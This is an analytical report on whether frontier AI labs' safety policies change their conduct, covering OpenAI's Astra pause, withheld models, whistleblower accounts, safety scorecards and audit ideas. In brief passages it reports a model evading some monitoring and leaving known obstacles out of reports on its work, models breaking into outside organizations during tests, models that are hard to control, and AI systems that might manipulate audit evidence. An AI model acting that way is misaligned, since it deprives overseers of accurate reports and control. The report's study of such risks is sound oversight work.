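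| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | Critical finding | Partly |
| Limiting customers' access to Astra's hacking abilities | Critical rating | Not easily |

Some news coverage gave the framework more credit than this. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* links the two-week training pause to the evidence about Astra. In August, OpenAI mentioned both that evidence and the breach as causes, but in its September account it wrote that the pause followed the breach and was meant to make the training systems more secure.

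The timing also suggests that the breach caused the early steps, because the slowdown began before OpenAI invoked the threshold. OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing down its testing while it improved security. They said this earlier in the same week as the Astra announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before that announcement.

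The restrictions on customers are better evidence that the policy affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI tested its existing customer safeguards against the July incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the breach gave the company a reason to secure its research systems but much less reason to strengthen the protections on its products. Something else must have led it to make Astra less useful to paying customers, and the Critical rating is the most obvious explanation.

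Other explanations are possible. Anthropic had already restricted its most capable model because of similar abilities, so OpenAI could have been following a rival's example. It may also have worried about being blamed for a serious attack. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for unrestricted release also advertises how capable it is, though this would not explain why OpenAI accepted weeks of delay to its research.

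Governments were also pressing the company. The letter from fifteen state attorneys general came four days before the announcement. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote for regulators, also draws on the Preparedness Framework, so ignoring the Critical threshold would have been legally risky in California as well as embarrassing. In that respect, it is hard to treat the law and the policy as rival explanations, because the law makes a company's own policy riskier to ignore.

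OpenAI's staff may have pushed for caution, but little public evidence shows how much they influenced the August decisions. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher there, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". His comment suggests that he supported the pause, but it doesn't show who asked for it.

Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to pause, but it too paused some training while it improved its security, after its own models broke into outside organizations during tests that summer. This suggests that a leading lab may stop some training after a security incident even without a written commitment to do so. The comparison is rough because Anthropic still had a safety policy and faced similar outside pressure.

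The framework may have had its largest effect before any of these decisions. OpenAI had to test Astra thoroughly to learn that it might be Critical. The framework calls for such tests before release, and during development if the company expects a severe risk. A company without the framework would probably have tested a model's hacking skills anyway, if only to sell it to security firms. But it might have tested later, and it would have had no agreed score above which senior staff had to make a decision.

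### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) both link the decision to security concerns. The Associated Press article also describes it as part of a wider push in the industry to slow the development of more autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

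The engineers preparing the launch could not ship the model. The cause is harder to identify than in August. Crossing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks can't by itself explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released a model at that level. The framework could still have been the cause if staff found the existing safeguards too weak for the new version. Public pressure is at least as plausible a cause. California was investigating the company, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left around the same time and criticized its culture.

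OpenAI didn't stop every model with the same version number. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The decision therefore seems to have been specific to Astra, which would fit either a safety problem with that model or more outside attention to the most powerful model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It rated the new model Critical for cyberattacks and High for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement means that the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. No model the company had previously released had reached that level. The launch came with stricter safeguards that could hinder some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and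 Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

Outside testing led to at least one change before the release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received early access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version that had its outer biological filters switched off and rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and a week later it received updated versions, including one that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably not about to get a dangerous product. Still, the finding led engineers to repair a second layer of protection less than two weeks before the launch.

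OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it, so the policy plausibly affected ordinary engineering work through this testing. The testing also disrupted work much less than a halt would have.

It is unclear whether the seven weeks made the next model safer overall. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring and more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what the model would refuse. Mowshowitz wrote that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks "are not nothing", but he did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

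The summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last one the public had used, rather than with the model OpenAI withheld. An outsider therefore can't tell from the summary which problem, if any, the engineers fixed between the withheld model and the new one.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar decision a few months earlier. In spring 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was better at hacking than its other models, to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone. In June it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

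Penn's phrase describes a judgement about how careful to be. A company applying a rule would more naturally say that a test had crossed a threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready. Penn didn't credit the Responsible Scaling Policy, though one remark to a journalist can't rule out that it played a part. Anthropic restricted the model even though the policy no longer committed the company to delaying a release in these circumstances.

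The restriction still cost Anthropic sales to everyone outside the first group of customers. It also had some commercial advantages. Security firms could use the model to find flaws before attackers did, and Anthropic avoided being the company whose public product enabled a wave of break-ins. OpenAI has the same incentives, which makes it harder to argue that it restricted Astra only because its framework required it to.

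On the other hand, Anthropic had spent years testing models against thresholds and arguing about what each result required. Staff who have done this may be quicker to consider restricting a dangerous model, even when no clause requires it. If so, the policy influenced the Mythos decision through their habits, which a release announcement would not show.

### How much a halt can prove

Let *p* be the probability that a company with a policy would halt in a given situation, and *q* the probability that it would have halted without one. If the policy never prevents a halt that would otherwise have happened, the probability that a particular halt happened because of the policy is (*p* − *q*)/*p*.

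If OpenAI was 95% likely to stop risky research runs after the breach, and would have been 90% likely to do so with no framework, the chance that the framework was necessary is only about 5%. If the figures for restricting Astra were 90% and 60%, the chance would be one in three. These numbers are only illustrative. A dramatic halt can be weak evidence that a framework made a difference, because the more alarming the event before it, the more likely any company was to stop.

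A halt would be much better evidence if the only new fact were a test result, with no incident or official complaint before it. OpenAI's decision about Astra on 6 August comes closer to this than anything else it did that summer, because the model had harmed nobody, but the decision came within weeks of the breach.

Halts are also an odd measure of success, because a policy that works well should produce few of them. If engineers finish the safeguards before the model needs them, the company has no reason to stop, as when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections already in place. OpenAI paused partly because it was unprepared. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that OpenAI had warned others for more than a year that safeguards were needed and "didn't do it themselves".

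The length of a halt also matters. OpenAI held up its largest training run for a few weeks at most, and the first Astra release came within a month of the announcement. The company accepted this delay in the middle of a race with Anthropic, but it has not yet had to decide whether to accept a year-long delay under the framework's clause about halting all further development.

OpenAI probably already has better evidence about August, because its framework requires it to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasons. The records on Astra should show whether anyone proposed continuing as before, and whether the threshold changed their mind. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but the public can't.

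## What employees and whistleblowers report

Employees see parts of a decision that companies don't publish. They know whether the people making it had read the safety policy, whether anyone changed their mind when a colleague quoted it, and how managers treated that colleague afterwards. A company's documents could describe an excellent process while its staff are too nervous to report that a test went badly.

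### How far outsiders can check an insider

Strictly, whistleblowing means reporting a particular wrong to someone who can act on it, such as a board, a regulator or a court. It is the easiest kind of testimony to check, because it concerns a specific event and often comes with documents. People who publish resignation statements sign them, so readers can find out when they worked at the company and on what. But many of these statements judge the company as a whole, and no record can confirm that judgement. When employees speak to a reporter anonymously, only the reporter knows whether they were in a position to see what they describe, so readers have to rely on how many sources there are and whether the company disputes the details.

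Anonymous reporting has far outpaced public disclosure over the past year, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for their protection. AIWI has documented six named cases from AI and technology companies and 16 anonymous ones.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected his and other departure statements in *OpenAI*.

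Days later, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They may have worked closely together, so their accounts may not be fully independent, but the accounts match what Leike had said under his own name.

OpenAI had not said how much the team would get each year, so it could have provided very little in the first year and still kept its promise by 2027. But it dissolved the team the same month Leike left, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts this as the first of three safety structures the company took apart, although OpenAI denies disbanding the most recent, its preparedness team.

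Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a joint post, reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They cited the Preparedness Framework as a way of making the company's safety work more systematic. Leike had complained about resources, but the framework covers testing and safeguards, so OpenAI could have followed it fully and still left his researchers unable to run their experiments. The company's records of who used its computers would show how large the shortfall was.

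### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

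This is the best-confirmed claim by OpenAI insiders, because journalists could read the agreements themselves. If few former employees criticized OpenAI's safety practices before 2024, the agreements make it hard to tell whether the rest were satisfied or stayed quiet to keep their shares.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they cover illegal acts, and many of the risks the group feared were not yet illegal. They asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with company boards, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline.

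Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the dangers of advanced AI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company afterward with a similar complaint about research on AI's economic effects, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. The two men worked on different subjects, which makes their shared complaint more credible than either account alone. But neither described a test or safeguard that a safety framework requires.

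### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Hopkins (2026) observed in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that nobody at Anthropic denied it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

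Coxon objected mainly to the race itself, and he could be right even if Anthropic's staff followed every rule in its policy. Hubinger's reply is in some ways more striking than the resignation, since he still worked for the company he was criticizing. Public criticism from a senior employee suggests that Anthropic tolerates at least some open disagreement about risk, but it doesn't show whether such disagreement changes what the company trains.

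David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is more relevant to written policies. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do.

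He also criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Five days before the essay appeared, the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so its leaders were willing to stop at least one launch.

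If Robinson is right, stricter wording in the framework would not help much. A framework can require tests before a launch, but staff who go straight to the next launch have little time to ask what the tests missed. His essay offers an informed opinion and does not allege that OpenAI skipped a particular step, so outsiders can't check it against a record.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

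In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

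OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
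- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave was that she had read an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, she said, and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so.

In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI responded that all three employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the details, and privacy and employment law can make it hard for a company to do so. As a result, the public has much more detail from the employees than from OpenAI.

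The two sides also disagree about how settled the written rules were. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies". Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the breach investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but had not explained how it applied to auditors the company had itself invited. Dated copies of the rules would show whether OpenAI had explained this.

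The timing of the dismissals is only weak evidence of retaliation. Safety researchers raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any safety researcher a company dismisses will have raised some recently. The same problem applies to two earlier cases at OpenAI, which fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in 2024 for alleged leaks (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner said the company had admonished him for sending the board a memo about poor security. Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarizes his account in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side. OpenAI later said his concerns had not led to his departure.

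Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Three disputed cases are more worrying than one, but they don't establish that OpenAI retaliated in any of them. To establish that, someone would need to compare these cases with how OpenAI treated similar violations by employees who had raised no concerns.

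Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not ended that work by November, when it announced its pilot of embedded assessments with METR and others. They also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, particularly if staff can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals, but only current employees can provide the evidence. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

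### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which staff had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

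The sources also described a debate about keeping the most capable models for internal use only. A policy focused on public release would do little to govern internal use, even though the companies' own engineers would work with the models every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

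Neither reply, as quoted, disputes the central claim about the models. OpenAI's own report that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model also makes the claim more believable. It is less clear how common the fears are. The sources included people outside the two companies, and a worried employee is more likely to talk to a reporter than a contented one. Some also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but that prediction can't show that executives have already ignored a policy.

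### Whether staff know and trust the reporting channels

Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the problem inside their organization, according to AIWI's *Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*. Employees who see colleagues ignoring a lab's safety policy are therefore likely to report it internally first, provided they know the internal channel exists and trust it.

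AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and found that "a large share" did not know of or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said they felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

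AIWI gives no sample size for either the interviews or the survey, so these results show that the problem exists but not how common it is. A random sample of about 100 employees would be enough to estimate how common it is at a large lab to within ten percentage points, but people who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions are self-selected. AIWI has also designed a larger survey with Coventry University for staff at six AI companies. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about who employs them, which protects them but will make it hard to compare how well different labs' channels work.

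*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. AI workers are a much wider group than the staff of leading labs, so the finding may not apply to people who work under a safety framework.

Staff have some reason to fear whistleblowing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that it harmed people's career prospects in 43–57% of cases. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. These were cases that had become known, so people who reported a problem quietly and saw their employer fix it would be much less likely to be included.

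The companies' written policies for reporting concerns look better. Four companies told the Future of Life Institute in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain a violation occurred. *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), an earlier set of answers, lists breaches of a company's own safety framework among the things staff can report. In mid-2025, employees could not easily compare these promises because OpenAI was the only one of six leading companies that had published its whistleblowing policy.

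OpenAI expanded that policy in January 2026 after AIWI and other experts sent the company detailed criticism. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a problem that better wording may not solve, which is that OpenAI's channels ran through the same legal team that would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

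### What the law protects

Legal protection depends on who reports and what they report. The table lists the main laws that apply to staff at leading labs, along with one American bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of any law or regulation | In force |
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
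| EU AI Act, Article 87 | People covered by the EU's general whistleblower rules | A breach of the AI Act | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI | Introduced in May 2025, still a bill in August 2026 |

The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) that the first law in the table protects reports made inside a company as well as those made to the government. That law became more useful when SB 53 required large developers to follow their published frameworks, because an employee who reports a breach of the framework is now probably reporting a violation of the law. But an employee who reported that Anthropic had broken only its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and not the framework it publishes to satisfy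 SB 53, might not have the same protection.

SB 53 goes further for some employees by protecting warnings about a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The definition would probably cover someone who tests for dangerous capabilities, but perhaps not a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also excludes contractors, such as those who used Anthropic's models without the biological weapons filters and were well placed to notice that the filters were missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that including contractors could improve accountability but might require developers to add reporting channels.

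Even a strong law helps only employees who can show why they were fired. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that the firing of OpenAI's safety executive was retaliation, and that remaining staff will draw their own conclusions. Their co-author Karl Koch, who founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger laws, argued in October that the dismissal of the three researchers showed the danger of letting AI companies police themselves (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

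### Insiders who say the policies work

Some insiders say the policies changed their work for the better. Karnofsky says this about Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team defended its testing of GPT-4o. Both had taken part in the work they defended.

The dismissed researchers' praise is more persuasive because they had less reason to flatter OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. They counted the Hugging Face investigation and that summer's work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements.

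Robinson's description of a broken culture covers the same company and the same months. Both accounts can be true, because employees may be free to object and still be overruled when a launch is due. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a public letter calling for slower development. Many of them evidently felt able to criticize the industry's pace openly, although signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone to a particular release.

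### How to weigh the accounts

People who resign over safety tend to be more worried than those who stay, and some have a reputation or a new job to think about. Those who stay have the opposite incentives, since their shares and careers depend on the company. What people say or do deserves more weight when it goes against their own interests, as with Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement and Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic's policy had led security staff to neglect routine work.

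The number of accounts also matters, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader initially sees a 25% chance that a practice happened, and each witness is three times as likely to describe it if it happened as if it didn't. One account raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 75%. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 50%. What two dozen people told Mills is therefore weaker evidence than two dozen independent observations would be, because many of them may have heard about the same tests from the same colleagues.

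By this standard, the best-supported claim is that launch schedules reduced the time for safety work at OpenAI. Staff and testers complained of rushed testing in 2024 and 2025, and Robinson made a similar complaint in 2026. The complaints concerned different models and appeared in different publications. OpenAI has generally defended the quality of its tests rather than denied that it shortened them.

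Insiders have published far fewer accounts of how Anthropic's staff handle a deadline or a disputed test. This may be because its practices are better, or because its employees are more loyal or more reluctant to embarrass a company they joined for its reputation for safety. Much of the detail about Anthropic's failures comes from its own reports.

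## How the effect has been measured and could be measured better

What outsiders learn from employees depends on who decides to talk. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking the same questions about every company, as several groups have done in published scorecards. The scorecards help readers compare what companies promise and disclose, but the people who compile them rarely see any work inside a company.

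### What the scorecards grade

The scorecard closest to a test of compliance covers the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards people for reporting weaknesses in its AI systems. They searched documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company got a point only if the researchers found a document showing that it had done what the question described.

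In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, graded the text of twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including testing, governance and harm the companies' products had already caused. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

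| | Wang and colleagues | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Items graded | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 criteria | 37 indicators |
| Evidence | Company disclosures up to 31 December 2024 | Published frameworks | Public information and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
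| Typical | Mean of 53% | Median of 18% | D- (fifth of nine) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments and 34% on SaferAI's assessment of its framework, mostly because SaferAI's criteria were more demanding. Many of the White House commitments asked for fairly basic steps, while SaferAI compared AI companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades.

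Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, though some may have kept their defences secret. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies scored 100% for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. The others had nothing to mark, so they could score 100% without any engineering.

Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. On yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree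 about half the time, so the wording of the commitments evidently left a lot of room for judgement.

This scorecard has no baseline, which is a bigger problem for measuring an effect. The automated part of the search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. A practice from that spring could therefore count towards a promise the company had not yet made. Companies that signed in the first round scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the second round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report on each commitment, partly to clarify whether it led the companies to do anything they would not have done otherwise.

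SaferAI's researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They graded only the text of the frameworks, so a company could get that score by copying sentences from its rivals.

Many commitments are too vague for anyone to measure compliance with them. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Even someone with full access to a company's records could not tell whether it had broken a promise to consider something "as appropriate".

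The Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring practice, because its experts also look at test results and safety incidents. But the institute says that it can't verify individual company claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to observe. Both scorecards rate Anthropic's framework as the strongest, but the ratings aren't independent, because the institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence SaferAI had gathered.

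Changes in the index over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter of 2025 to C in July 2026. In between, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel, so the grade could have fallen even if OpenAI's engineers worked exactly as before. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. Several companies had weakened their written pledges, so the description is fair for the pledges, but a weaker pledge doesn't establish that anyone tested a model less carefully.

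The institute's survey produced one direct observation about the order of work, OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's framework, so asking companies when they did things and in what order seems more informative than asking whether they have a policy.

METR has had much better access than the graders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages removed from the public version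 of the risk report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. This access helps METR judge whether a model is dangerous and whether the company's reasoning is sound, but METR was not trying to find out whether a policy had changed what staff did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, found limited evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice.

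### Launch records, test logs and code changes

To learn how a policy affects engineers, an auditor could start with records that companies already keep. For each model, they would need to know when the company set the release date, when reviewers received the final version, what the reviewers concluded, and when the model shipped. Records from ten launches would be enough to show whether reviews usually begin after managers have fixed the release date, as happened with GPT-4o, and whether a bad result ever changes that date.

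Test logs would also show which version of the model the staff tested, how many attempts it got at each task, and how many hours experts spent on it. They could settle the dispute about whether OpenAI often tested an earlier version than the one it released. Code histories record who changed each line and when, so they could help an auditor find out when a filter came on and trace a setting that turned it off, such as the one that left Anthropic's contractor platforms unfiltered.

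These records mainly measure compliance. To find an effect, the auditor would have to look at why engineers acted as well as what they did. The policy probably didn't cause a safeguard if a planning document from before the policy already included it. If an engineer withdrew a proposal to weaken a filter an hour after a colleague quoted the policy, the policy probably mattered. The auditor could check Karnofsky's statement that people at Anthropic often argued this way, because many of those arguments were presumably in writing.

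An audit like this needs access to confidential systems, someone who understands them, and a rule against deleting the records. Staff could still improve the record without improving the work. They could mention the policy in the paperwork for decisions they had already made, start a token test months before launch so that the log shows a long testing period, or move an awkward argument from a chat channel to a phone call.

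The auditor can make this harder by choosing which launches to examine after they have happened, relying on time stamps that staff can't edit, and interviewing people who disagreed with the decision. The sample should include models that the company delayed or cancelled. Otherwise the audit would miss the cases where the policy had its largest effect.

### Anthropic's plan for central records

Anthropic may soon have much of the data needed for such an audit. One goal on its public roadmap is to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to analyse them. It wants to catch theft, sabotage, and training that conflicts with the published principles for Claude's behaviour.

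Anthropic doesn't list compliance with its safety policy among the things the AI will look for, but the same records could help measure it. An AI system could read every entry, while a human auditor would have to read a sample. It could report how long staff took to respond to each worrying test result, or list each time someone switched off a safeguard and the reason they gave. If the records go back far enough, it could make the same measurements for the periods before and after a rule changed.

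The plan has weaknesses as a source of evidence about Anthropic. The company decides which work counts as critical, and it could leave out a system that nobody thinks of as risky. An AI that only read logs would have missed the unfiltered contractor platforms, because logging was also off there. Someone would need to compare the list of running systems with the list of those that produce records.

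The AI doing the analysis may also be closely related to the AI whose work it is checking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that once AI can do most research, analyses of threats from AI should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. A simple precaution is to plant known violations in the records and count how many the system finds. A report of no violations is useful evidence of compliance if the system found 18 of 20 planted ones, but weak evidence if it found only five.

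Constant monitoring could also discourage the employees whose concerns would be most informative, who may be slower to write that a launch looks unsafe if they know an AI reads everything. Outsiders would depend on Anthropic for access to the records and for assurance that nobody had altered them.

Anthropic has already tested on a small scale whether an extra check adds anything. For another roadmap goal, it reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training to see whether they matched Claude's published principles. In October 2026 it reported that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews were missing, and that it no longer ran the check routinely. A later repeat also found nothing.

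This comes close to directly measuring the counterfactual effect, which was roughly zero. But an ineffective check would also have found nothing extra. Anthropic could have tested whether the check was redundant or ineffective by slipping some deliberately unsuitable examples into the sample.

### Third-party compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outside organization assesses whether a company follows its own policy. Judging whether the policy is good enough to prevent a disaster would take an adequacy review. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how compliance reviews could work for AI companies and note that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning them.

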